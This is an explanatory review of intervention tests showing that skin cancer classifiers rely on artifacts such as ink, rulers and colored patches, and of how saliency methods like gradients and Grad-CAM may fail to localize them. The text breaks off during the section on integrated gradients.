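# How well saliency maps localize known artifacts in skin cancer classifiers

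## What are the artifacts, the classifiers and the maps?

A skin cancer classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a mole or other spot on the skin and returns a score for each possible diagnosis. Developers train it on thousands of photographs with known diagnoses, and it learns to use whatever in them predicts the diagnosis, including things that have nothing to do with skin. Clinical photographs also contain pen ink, rulers, colored patches, gel and dark corners, which researchers call artifacts. If an artifact appears more often with cancers than with harmless moles, or the reverse, a classifier can perform better by using it. Researchers usually look for this with a saliency map, an image that scores each part of the photograph by how much it mattered to the classifier's output.

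### Moles, melanomas and the dermatoscope

Melanoma is the deadliest skin cancer, but simple surgery can cure it at an early stage. It looks like the melanocytic nevus, the common benign mole, because both arise from melanocytes, the skin's pigment cells. *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* (Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler, 2018) describes nevi as usually symmetric in color and structure and melanomas as usually, "albeit not always", chaotic. Clinicians also use the ABCDE criteria, which *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children* (Scope) lists as asymmetry, border irregularity, color variegation, a diameter above 6 mm, and "evolving".

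Dermoscopy is the examination of a lesion through a dermatoscope, a handheld magnifier that the doctor usually presses against the skin. A layer of fluid or gel under the dermatoscope makes the upper skin more translucent, revealing structures below the surface. These include dots, globules, streaks and the pigment network, a honeycomb of brown lines. Dots and globules that vary in size, shape or color suggest melanoma, according to *Automatic Localization of Five Relevant Dermoscopic Structures Based on YOLOv8*. *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma* cites three meta-analyses in which dermoscopy was better than the unaided eye at diagnosing melanoma.

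### Where the photographs come from

Most of the photographs in this field come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership of universities and companies whose archive held 549,571 public images in 2026. ISIC also runs machine learning competitions, and two of its training sets appear throughout the literature.

HAM10000 contains 10,015 dermoscopic images that Tschandl and his coauthors gathered over 20 years from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Its seven diagnostic classes are imbalanced, with 6,705 nevi and 1,113 melanomas. ISIC 2019 is larger, with 25,331 training images in eight diagnostic classes. It includes HAM10000, an earlier ISIC set and a collection from Barcelona, so results on HAM10000 and ISIC 2019 are not independent.

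This mix of sources matters because clinics differ in their equipment, habits and patients. In HAM10000, 3,954 images came from a single camera system that the Vienna department uses to follow up high-risk patients, and only 24 of those images show melanomas. Another Vienna series, taken with a different device, has 680 melanomas among 3,363 images. Any visual trace of the first device would therefore predict "benign" very well.

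### How a network turns pixels into a score

The classifiers are mostly convolutional neural networks. In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification*, Van Molle, De Strooper and colleagues (2018) trained a small one on color images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has eight filters, each a grid of weights that covers 3 by 3 pixels. The network slides each filter across the image and records how strongly each spot matches the filter's pattern. The resulting grid, called a feature map, has high values where the pattern occurs.

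Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier layers, so they respond to combinations of simpler features. The first layers detect edges, and later ones detect textures and shapes. Pooling steps between them shrink the feature maps by keeping only the highest value in each small block. The last convolutional layers have 64 filters each. Three fully connected layers then weight and combine all the resulting values to produce the class scores.

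Larger networks work the same way. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) used VGG16, a standard design with 13 convolutional layers, in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. Its two outputs are the probabilities of "benign" and "malignant", which add up to one, and they counted an image as malignant if the probability of "malignant" was at least 0.4. The network's arithmetic does not separate lesion from background, so it processes a pixel of ink in the same way as a pixel of melanoma.

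### The artifacts and how they come to predict a diagnosis

*DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo et al., 2026) sorts the artifacts in public dermoscopic images into seven types: hair, dark corners, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. It also lists what annotators confuse with each type. The table leaves out hair and merges the two kinds of gel.

| Artifact | Appearance | Common lookalikes |
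|---|---|---|
| Ink | Irregular blue, black or violet traces | Blue-gray pigment inside the lesion; dark hair |
| Ruler | Straight edge or graduation marks | Straight dark hairs; ink lines along a ruler's edge |
| Colored patch | Uniform saturated color, sharp regular boundary | Strongly colored gel bubbles; ink; colored drapes |
| Gel | Bright ring near the image edge, or round bubbles with a rim | Small bright cysts inside the lesion; dark corners |
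| Dark corner | Underexposed area touching the image border | Dark lesions that extend to the border |

Some artifacts look like features of the lesion, which makes saliency maps harder to interpret. If a map highlights a bluish smear, the classifier may be responding to ink or to pigment that a dermatologist would also care about.

Clinicians have good reasons to leave most of these artifacts in the picture. Ink shows where to take the biopsy, a ruler records size, which is one of the warning signs, and gel is part of the technique. Dark corners come from the round lens. Zooming in removes them, but a large lesion then no longer fits in the frame (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2023). Curators remove some images afterward. Tschandl and his coauthors, for example, discarded images with obstructing gel bubbles but deliberately kept those with hairs.

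The same reasons can tie an artifact to a diagnosis. For example, doctors may use ink to outline the lesions that worry them, which *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* raises as a theoretical risk. *Global Saliency* (2019) used 12,563 clinical photographs, all with diagnoses confirmed under the microscope. Ink appeared in 58% of the photographs of melanomas and 48% of those of nevi, but it was more common in photographs of basal cell carcinoma (74%) and actinic keratosis (76%), a sun-induced lesion that some regard as a precursor of cancer. Ink was therefore related to the diagnosis in that collection, but it was a poor indicator of melanoma.

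Dark corners are also more common in images of melanoma. When Pewton and colleagues assembled a test set of images with dark corners, they had too few harmless lesions and added 1,493 more to balance it. The zoom problem is a plausible cause, since melanomas tend to be large, though nobody seems to have shown that it accounts for the imbalance. Nauta and colleagues note that rulers also occur more often with malignant lesions in the ISIC images.

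The colored patches, bright elliptical objects near the edge of the picture, are the extreme case. In the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues downloaded, they appear in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones, so a patch perfectly predicts "benign" within this dataset. The most likely explanation is that some contributor of benign images used them routinely. The pattern would not hold at a clinic that used them for every patient.

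Papers use different names for these objects. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, call them "band-aids". Nauta and colleagues call the same objects "colour calibration charts"; they fetched their images with Rieger's code and reused the masks that Rieger's team had made to locate the patches. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) describes "patches applied to the patient skin", and Gómez-Martínez and colleagues describe "colored adhesive markers". Both descriptions fit, but without shared masks they are the only evidence of a match, and these categories may be broader. "Colored patch" is the safest name because it doesn't imply what the object was for.

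### What a saliency map is

A saliency map is computed for one photograph and one output score. It is an array the size of the photograph, with a number for each pixel or region, which software displays as colors over the photograph. Suppose a classifier gives a melanoma probability of 0.8 to a photograph of a brown mole with an arc of purple ink on the skin beside it. If the bright colors fall on the ink while the mole stays dim, a viewer would naturally infer that the ink drove the score. If they fall on the mole's ragged border, the viewer will probably conclude that the classifier works much as a dermatologist does.

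Saliency methods differ in what they calculate from the network. One early method measures how much the class score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, probably the most familiar method in this literature, works from the last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Pewton and colleagues describe the bright yellow regions of their Grad-CAM maps as areas that the network uses heavily for its prediction. Most people read such maps this way, but that assumption needs testing. A map is called faithful if it reflects what the classifier computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. A map can easily be plausible without being faithful, because a bright spot on a mole looks sensible whatever produced it.

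### Presence, detection and reliance

Discussions of artifacts often run together three claims:

1. **Presence:** the artifact is in the image.
2. **Detection:** something inside the network responds to the artifact.
3. **Reliance:** the output changes because the artifact is there or not.

Whether an artifact is present can be judged by looking at the photograph. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues labeled 20,211 images for the presence of artifacts. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) produced artifact masks for ISIC 2019, which are binary images that mark which pixels belong to the ink, the ruler or the dark border. Neither project's labels depend on how a classifier behaves.

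The 2018 study by Van Molle and colleagues is a good example of evidence for detection. They trained their small network on 12,838 ISIC images, 928 of them malignant, then enlarged each feature map to the size of the input photograph and overlaid it in green. They inspected the overlays by eye and found that some maps highlighted lesion borders, darker regions within the lesion and particular skin types, all of which dermatologists attend to. Other maps highlighted hair, specular reflections, gel and rulers.

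The researchers warned that artifacts could bias a network if one class had many of them, but they did not conclude that this network diagnosed cancer partly from rulers. They added that their visualizations established no causal relation between the detected features and the output. They were right to be careful, because the later layers may give a ruler-sensitive feature map almost no weight. They may even use it to discount the ruler, which would help a network that treats irregular edges as a sign of cancer to ignore the edges of a measuring scale. The map may also detect straight dark lines in general rather than rulers in particular. And the network was weak. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one, was 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5.

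The VGG16 network of Nauta and colleagues illustrates the difference between detecting an artifact and relying on it. They took a pretrained network, froze its convolutional layers and trained only the final layers on ISIC skin images. Any sensitivity the convolutional filters had to bright ellipses therefore predated the training on skin images, so any tendency to classify lesions with ellipses as benign had to come from the final layers.

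Saliency maps do not clearly support any one of the three claims. People use them to learn what a network relies on, but a map could highlight a ruler merely because the network detects it, or because rulers have sharp edges and the method is sensitive to edges.

### Why known artifacts make a good test

A saliency map is faithful if it highlights what the classifier used, but for most images nobody knows what that was. Suppose a map highlights the left border of a melanoma. A dermatologist can say whether that border is abnormal, but not whether the classifier's score depended on it. Comparing the map with the dermatologist's opinion would test only whether the map is plausible.

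Artifacts avoid this problem because researchers can test whether a classifier relies on them without using the map. They can add a colored patch to a photograph or remove one, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how much the classifier's score changes, as Nauta and colleagues did. An artifact also has a fairly definite outline, so a mask can mark the area a faithful map should highlight. Lesion features are much harder to test separately, because removing an irregular border also changes the lesion's shape, size and perhaps diagnosis.

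A map fails the test if it misses a patch that the score depends on heavily, or if it highlights a patch whose removal leaves the score unchanged, which is a false alarm. A fair test therefore needs some classifiers that rely on the artifact and some that don't. If researchers tested only classifiers that rely on it, a method that highlights every bright ellipse would look excellent.

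## How is it known that a classifier uses an artifact?

The best evidence that a classifier relies on an artifact comes from an intervention test, which compares the classifier's scores for two versions of a photograph, one with the artifact and one without. A trained network is a fixed calculation, so if the versions differ only in the artifact, the artifact must have caused any change in the score. In practice the versions usually differ in other ways too, because it is hard to draw on skin or erase a patch without disturbing other pixels. The strength of the evidence depends largely on how well the test's designers dealt with these other differences.

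### Ink drawn on real skin

For *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler, Fink and colleagues photographed 130 melanocytic lesions (107 nevi and 23 melanomas) with and without markings from a gentian violet surgical pen. They also cropped the marked photographs by hand to remove the ink. The classifier was a convolutional network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved for the European market as a medical device. In the table, sensitivity is the share of melanomas the network flagged, and specificity is the share of nevi it classified as benign.

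| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| With ink, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The network classified 90 of the 107 nevi as benign without ink, but only 49 with it. The AUC fell much less, which suggests that ink raised the scores of both nevi and melanomas. This would keep the ranking mostly intact but push many nevi above the fixed threshold for melanoma. The effect on melanomas is harder to see in these figures because the network already flagged 22 of the 23 without ink.

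Cropping does not isolate the effect of the ink. The network correctly classified 104 nevi in the cropped images, against 90 in the photographs that never had ink, so cropping must have helped for some reason besides removing the ink, perhaps by enlarging the lesion or cutting away other distracting background. The comparison of marked and unmarked skin is therefore more reliable. The two photographs of a lesion may have differed slightly in pressure, angle or light, but such random differences are unlikely to explain why the network misclassified 41 more nevi when the skin was marked.

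The researchers suspected that ink was more common among the melanomas in the training set, but their result doesn't depend on that guess or on their gradient heat maps, which also highlighted the blue markings.

### Scale bars added by software

Digital editing avoids the problem of two exposures. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) superimposed six scale bars from different manufacturers on images of 130 lesions, again 107 nevi and 23 melanomas. They ran all 910 images, including the clean originals, through Moleanalyzer-pro, a market-approved network trained on more than 150,000 images.

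Without a scale bar, the network had a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. Four of the six bars cut the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network labels every harmless mole a melanoma. Two bars also reduced the AUC significantly, to 0.520 and 0.848. An AUC of 0.520 is barely better than guessing, so that bar removed most of the network's ability to tell the lesions apart, whereas ink seems only to have shifted all the scores upward. Sensitivity did not change significantly with any bar.

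The other two bars made no significant difference to specificity, so this network's reliance on rulers depends on which ruler is in the picture. If a saliency map doesn't highlight a ruler, that could be a miss for one design and correct for another, and the two cases can't be distinguished in a study that pools all rulers.

One weakness of software overlays is that a pasted bar may not look quite like one in a real photograph. A network can react to an object because it is unfamiliar, without having learned any link between that object and cancer. Nauta and colleagues' study of colored patches gives some idea of how large this effect can be.

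### Colored patches, removed and inserted

Nauta's team removed patches from benign images and added them to malignant ones, which never had any in their dataset. To remove a patch, they used inpainting, in which a second network fills a masked area with plausible pixels. This network had learned to repair pictures of celebrity faces, and the team trained it further on skin images without patches so that it would fill the gap with skin. They also enlarged the masks slightly, because a leftover rim of color might have led the network to restore the patch.

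Patches were cut out of benign images and pasted beside malignant lesions. Images in which the patch overlapped the lesion were then discarded, leaving 361 of the 492 malignant test images.

Their main measure is the mean absolute deviation (MAD), the average size of the change in the classifier's probability. For removal it is

$$\text{MAD}_{\text{benign}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\left|P(\text{benign} \mid x^{-}) - P(\text{benign} \mid x)\right|$$

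where $A$ is the set of benign test images with a patch, $x$ is one of those images, and $x^{-}$ is the same image after inpainting. The formula for insertion has the same form:

$$\text{MAD}_{\text{malignant}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\left|P(\text{malignant} \mid x^{+}) - P(\text{malignant} \mid x)\right|$$

Here $B$ is the set of malignant images and $x^{+}$ is the image with a pasted patch. The absolute value discards the direction of the change, so the team also counted how often the correct class became less probable and how often the diagnosis flipped. They took these measurements for the original VGG16 classifier and for a second one they trained after inpainting every patch in the training set.

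| Edit | Classifier | MAD | Correct class less probable | Diagnosis flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign image | Original | 0.268 | 99.7% | 21.1% |
| Patch removed from benign image | Retrained | 0.044 | 40.4% | 0.6% |
| Patch inserted into malignant image | Original | 0.462 | 98.9% | 69.5% |
| Patch inserted into malignant image | Retrained | 0.206 | 93.4% | 33.5% |

Inserting patches into the images lowered the original classifier's sensitivity from 0.886 to 0.191. The paper says the classifier missed 69.5% of the cancers it had first detected, but that figure matches the drop in sensitivity only if it is a share of all 361 images. The classifier missed about 78% of the cancers it had first detected.

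To check whether the inpainting itself had caused the changes, the team inpainted random ellipses in test images that had no patch. The edited images were nearly identical to the originals, with a mean structural similarity of 0.970 (1 is a perfect match). The probabilities mostly stayed the same, with a slight drift toward "benign". Removing real patches moved the probabilities the other way, toward "malignant", so the side effect of inpainting can't explain the main result. A few random ellipses did cause a large drop in the probability of cancer. Many of these covered part of the lesion, and a small number erased ruler markings, which suggests that this classifier may use rulers too.

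A pasted patch could also affect the classifier by hiding the skin beneath it. To test this, the team inpainted the same areas without pasting anything. The large drops did not appear, so they were caused by the patch itself rather than its position.

Removing patches had a smaller effect than inserting them, probably because the benign images with patches were already easy to classify. The original classifier got 99.9% of them right with the patch and 78.8% without it, but only 53.7% of the benign images that never had one. A classifier can rely on a patch and still classify the image correctly without it, so the flip rate alone understates reliance. The change in probability is a better standard for judging a saliency map.

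The retrained classifier is the most interesting part of the study for testing saliency maps because it never saw a patch in training and so could not have learned that patches mean "benign". Removing patches from benign images did not affect its diagnoses. Yet pasting patches into malignant images flipped a third of its diagnoses and cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. The researchers suggest that this happened because the patches were unlike anything in its training data. Whatever the reason, the patches changed the classifier's output, which counts as reliance.

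A control model is a classifier whose maps serve as a comparison because tests have shown that it does not use the artifact. Nauta's retrained classifier would make a poor control because it passes the intervention test on benign images but fails it on malignant ones. If a map marked a pasted patch beside a cancer, someone who knew only how the network was trained would wrongly call it a false alarm. Removing an artifact from the training data is therefore not enough to make a control, and researchers also have to run the intervention test on the retrained network, preferably on the same images for which they compute maps.

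### Hiding the lesion

Another kind of experiment removes the lesion and keeps the artifacts. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) gradually removed information from ISIC images, then trained and tested networks on what was left. The AUC was 86.3% with intact images, 77.1% with a black box over the lesion, and still 71.1% when the box covered at least 70% of the image. They called the result disturbing because networks trained and tested without the lesion scored above a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance, and concluded that it "strongly suggests spurious correlations guiding the models".

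The experiment proves that something other than the lesion's appearance predicts the diagnosis in these datasets, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it. A network trained on images without the lesion can do better than chance only by using other cues, while one trained on whole images may hardly use those cues because the lesion is a better predictor.

The follow-up by Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, supports this reading. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the average training image and trained new networks. The AUC fell by 4.8 points for networks trained on intact lesions and by 11.3 points for those trained with the largest boxes covering the lesions, so the latter did depend more on the background. This still isn't an intervention test, because each condition had its own network.

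The figures also show that artifacts explain only part of the performance without lesions. When a box covered the lesion and an average background surrounded it, the AUC was still 67.0%, although almost nothing remained except the size and position of the box. Lesion size is a legitimate warning sign, though these photographs have no common scale. Some of the performance therefore probably comes from size rather than from ink or rulers.

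### Looking for dependence without editing images

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, left the images alone and looked for statistical traces of reliance in the scores. Their criterion is

$$X \not\perp \hat{Y} \mid Y$$

where $X$ is a feature such as the area of the colored patch, $\hat{Y}$ is the classifier's prediction and $Y$ is the true diagnosis. In words, the feature and the prediction are still related once the diagnosis is held fixed. Suppose someone looks only at benign lesions and finds that the ones with larger patches get lower melanoma scores. The diagnosis can't explain the difference, because it is the same for all of them.

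Reimers's team ran three statistical tests for each feature. The simplest subtracts the class average from both the feature and the prediction, then uses a linear model to measure how much of the remaining variance in one is explained by the other. They shuffled the values a thousand times and called the result significant if it was higher than 99% of the results from shuffled values. The other two tests can also detect nonlinear relations. They counted a feature as used if at least two of the three tests were positive.

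By this standard, 22 of 23 classifier outputs used colored patches. These outputs are much less independent than 23 separate classifiers would be, since 15 come from variants of one published design and the other 8 are the class outputs of a single ensemble. To check the method, the team tested four features that should carry almost no useful information, such as the angle of the lesion in the frame. The majority rule flagged these in only 2 of 92 cases.

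Both of those cases, however, involved the image's position in the ISIC archive, which is not visible in the pixels. Images from one source have consecutive numbers, so the predictions presumably depended on something else that differs between sources. Colored patches also differ between sources. Most of the test images for patches came from SONIC, a study of moles in children, and the same tests indicated that 20 of the 23 outputs used the patient's age. A classifier that responded to young skin and ignored the patches might therefore still have tested positive for patches. The researchers acknowledge that their method treats features as separable when real ones overlap. Their finding fits well with the intervention tests on VGG16, but by itself it shows only an association.

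Unlike saliency maps, the method can test whether a classifier uses features that don't occupy a region of the image, such as a patient's age or the asymmetry of a lesion. Of the 12 features that Reimers and colleagues tested, only the patches occupy a region.

### Training a classifier toward a known target

Researchers can also decide in advance what a classifier will learn, for example by adding an artificial mark, known as a planted artifact, to the training images of one class. Adebayo and colleagues used planted signals to test explanation methods. Bissoto, Valle and Avila instead built "trap sets" from real photographs, chosen so that artifacts went with one diagnosis in training and the opposite one in testing. A ResNet18 network, another standard design, had an AUC of 44.7% on the trap test, worse than guessing, against 72.2% on a separate dermoscopic collection. A network that relied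 on the artifacts would be expected to do this badly, because in the trap test they pointed to the wrong diagnosis. But the trap covered seven artifacts at once, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered the AUC.

Choosing real images is risky because a feature rarely appears without others. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, a study of concept methods, which explain a classifier through named clinical features rather than pixels. They did not test saliency maps, but their problems with controls would apply to maps too.

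Their own method used an image generator with an adjustable setting for each of seven dermoscopic features. They turned up one setting at a time and measured how much a classifier's score changed. To test the method, they trained classifiers to detect a single feature each and checked whether the method identified that feature. They trained one to detect blue-whitish veil, a hazy patch of color over part of a lesion, by having it separate the quarter of images with the highest veil scores from the quarter with the lowest.

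The method failed on this classifier because of the classifier's design. Veil was so rare that the two groups hardly differed in it (0.33 standard deviations), while they differed by 1.22 standard deviations in vascular structures. The classifier had apparently learned the wrong feature, and the method's result reflected that. A similar mistake would be easy to make with artifacts, because someone who selected melanomas with rulers and nevi without them might also be selecting for large lesions or one clinic's camera.

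Rahman's team then paired images that had the same diagnosis and similar values for the other six features but differed strongly in the target. The method identified the target in all 16 new classifiers, while TCAV, an established concept method, did so in 11. When the team rebuilt the pairs with labels from a second model, they had enough images for three of the four features, and their method identified the target in all 12 classifiers.

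Matching still leaves some doubt about what a classifier learned. Rahman and colleagues point out that such a control has "a known training target, not a known mechanism", since it may use something correlated with the target. Planting artifacts reduces this problem, because researchers can assign the marks at random within a class. Even then, the network may not use the mark if the lesion is informative enough, so researchers need an intervention test to confirm that it does.

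The same study included 18 classifiers trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, which gave them no real diagnosis to learn. Even so, 13% of the checks on them were positive and significant, and the rule for recognizing a working pigmentation detector would have accepted 4 of the 18. A network's score always changes a little when the image changes, and with enough images a small change becomes statistically significant. A significant intervention test is therefore weak evidence that a classifier relies on an artifact, unless the effect is clearly larger than in networks with nothing to rely on.

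The size of an effect is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the classifier's scores normally vary. The first shuffled-label classifier's largest response was only 0.023 times that of the melanoma classifiers, but its scores barely varied on any image. When the team divided each response by the normal spread of that classifier's scores, the ratio rose to 0.47. Mean absolute deviation has the same weakness, because a value of 0.04 could mean that a network ignores patches or just that all its outputs lie close together. Nauta's two classifiers can be compared fairly in this respect because their predictions on ordinary test images were very similar (correlation 0.96).

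### Which artifacts have proof of reliance

The remaining evidence concerns the datasets rather than any classifier. Bissoto, Valle and Avila labeled seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from a teaching atlas, and found only modest correlations with malignancy. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier work by Mikołajczyk and colleagues that found a strong correlation for black frames and ruler marks. The difference may be due to which images each team used. A correlation shows only that a classifier could gain from using the artifact. Networks can detect these objects. When Bissoto, Valle and Avila trained a separate detector for each artifact, the AUCs on ISIC images ranged from 85.3% for gel bubbles to 98.2% for rulers and patches.

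The table grades the evidence for each artifact. Dark corners and gel have only correlations behind them in these studies.

| Artifact | Model | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | Market-approved network, 2019 | Winkler, Fink and colleagues photographed the same lesions with and without ink | Intervention, strong |
| Ruler | Moleanalyzer-pro, 2021 | Winkler, Sies and colleagues added six scale bars, and four of them lowered specificity | Intervention, strong for those four designs |
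| Ruler | VGG16 on ISIC images | Nauta and colleagues saw the cancer probability drop in a few images when inpainting erased ruler marks | Intervention, but only a handful of cases |
| Colored patch | VGG16 on ISIC images | Nauta and colleagues removed and inserted patches and checked the side effects of both edits | Intervention, strong |
| Colored patch | 15 variants of one design and an ensemble | Reimers and colleagues found dependence in 22 of 23 outputs | Association, possibly due to image source or age |
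| Dark corner | No particular model | Pewton and colleagues found them more often in melanoma images | Correlation only |
| Gel | No particular model | Bissoto, Valle and Avila found at most a modest link with malignancy | Correlation only, weak |

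## How does each method compute its map?

Direct tests have shown that some classifiers rely on ink, certain rulers and colored patches. Whether a saliency map shows that reliance depends partly on how the method computes the map, so we can predict some failures before looking at any maps. Artifacts cause different difficulties because ruler ticks are thin, ink is dark, ticks and gel bubbles come in groups, and colored patches in the ISIC images count toward "benign".

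In the formulas below, $x$ is the photograph and $S_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$. Most methods use the score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities that add up to one.

### Plain gradients

The simplest map measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. There, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a given photograph $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

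$$S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

One backward pass through the network gives all the weights. Each pixel has three, one per color channel $k$, and the map keeps the largest in absolute size:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

The absolute value discards the direction of the effect, so ink that raises the melanoma score looks the same on the map as a patch that lowers it.

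A more serious problem is that the gradient doesn't measure what an intervention test measures. The test removes the whole artifact, while the gradient describes a tiny change to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example of how far apart these can be:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

ReLU, a standard component of these networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. A network can use it to compute $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ does and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0. If $x$ is the color intensity of a patch, a classifier could depend entirely on the patch and still have an empty gradient map there, because making a vivid patch slightly paler doesn't change the output.

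As a picture fades in from black, a network's output for the correct class can rise early and then barely change, which researchers call saturation. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) demonstrates this in a large network that classifies everyday photographs.

Plain gradients have advantages for thin and dark marks. The map has one value per pixel, so a tick three pixels wide can appear at its true width, and the formula doesn't penalize dark pixels. The map may look speckled, partly because each max-pooling step passes the gradient back only to the position with the highest value. Similarly, if a network takes the strongest response among ten ruler ticks, only the tick that produced it gets any gradient, whereas all ten do if the network adds the responses.

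### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives up pixel detail for a map that depends more clearly on the class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, which respond to complex patterns but still keep track of position. They average the gradient of the score over the $Z$ positions in each feature map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

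They then add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The result is a small grid. Software enlarges it to fit over the photograph, typically with bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighboring cells.

The grid limits how well Grad-CAM can mark anything thin. Many networks reduce a 224-pixel image to a final grid of 7 by 7, so each cell stands for a square 32 pixels wide, or 1,024 pixels. A ruler tick of 3 by 20 pixels fills 60 of them, about 6%. Even if the classifier relies on that tick alone and Grad-CAM marks exactly the right cell, the overlap (the area shared by the tick and the cell divided by the total area they cover) is only about 0.06.

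Interpolation changes this figure by an amount that depends on the cutoff. If only one cell is active and the tick lies at its center, the region above half the peak value covers about 630 pixels, giving an overlap of 0.10. The region above 15% of the peak, the cutoff that Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw boxes around objects, covers about 2,300 pixels, giving an overlap of 0.03. Grad-CAM can therefore do little better than a low overlap for a single tick, so a low overlap is weak evidence about whether the map is faithful.

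A whole ruler should do better. Ticks of the same size, spaced ten pixels apart along one row of cells, would fill about 19% of the row, and an artifact mask that includes the gaps between the ticks would fill 63%.

A cell also responds to an area far wider than the square it covers on the map. In VGG16, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a square only 16 pixels wide, but it depends on a window 196 pixels wide. The window grows over the 13 convolutional layers because each 3 by 3 filter draws on values one step away on every side, and each pooling layer between them doubles the distance in pixels that a step covers. Pixels near the middle of the window usually count most, because more connections lead from them to the cell. But a ruler 50 pixels away could still contribute to the activity of a bright cell over a lesion.

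Some evidence from skin images suggests that Grad-CAM does worse on small targets. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 HAM10000 images, measuring how well each map overlapped the lesion's outline across 19 cutoffs. Grad-CAM scored 0.171 on large lesions and 0.046 on small ones, the steepest fall of the seven. But integrated gradients, which gives every pixel a value, also fell from 0.087 to 0.031, so Grad-CAM's coarse grid is probably only part of the explanation. This is a test of plausibility, because no one knows whether the network used the whole lesion. The largest of the "small" lesions would still cover about 3,500 pixels in a 224×224 image, nearly 60 times the area of the ruler tick.

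Researchers can get a finer grid by using an earlier layer, as Aksoy did, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM became much worse at distinguishing classes as they moved to earlier layers in a ResNet.

Grad-CAM's coarse cells matter less for large artifacts. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks on HAM10000 and applied Grad-CAM, partly because it had passed earlier randomization tests. One map clearly highlighted the dark corners of the image. The team concluded that the network had learned a spurious correlation, but they didn't check this by removing the corners. On another image, the highlighted area covered nearly the whole lesion, and they called the explanation "clinically meaningless". Such a map could not separate ink on a lesion from the pigment beneath it.

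Averaging the gradients can hide an artifact too. Suppose a feature map for straight dark lines raises the melanoma score when it is active near the image edge and lowers the score when it is active in the center. If these gradients average to zero, the feature map gets a weight of zero and a ruler at the edge disappears from the heat map, even though it raised the score. This can't happen in networks such as ResNet, which average each feature map over all positions before a single final layer. In those networks the gradient is the same everywhere, and the score is, apart from a constant,

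$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The inner sum is the Grad-CAM value of one cell before the final ReLU, up to a constant factor. The map then divides the score exactly among the cells, so if ten ticks fall in ten different cells, each cell receives its own part of the score.

Grad-CAM's final ReLU matters most for colored patches. A patch lowers the malignant score, so the ReLU tends to remove it from the map for "malignant", and researchers have to compute the map for "benign" to see it. Many would compute only the map for the predicted class. Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into malignant images, and their original classifier still classified 19% of them as malignant. For those images, the map for the predicted class would probably leave out the patch.

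Finally, software often rescales each map so that its highest value is 1. Aksoy, for example, normalized every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. Rescaling removes information about the overall strength of the response. If retraining cut a classifier's reliance on patches by 80% but also weakened the rest of the map, the patch could look as bright as before.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to get around saturation. Their method compares the photograph with a baseline image $x'$ that is supposed to contain no information, usually a black one. It fades the photograph in from the baseline and adds up the gradients along the way:

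$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

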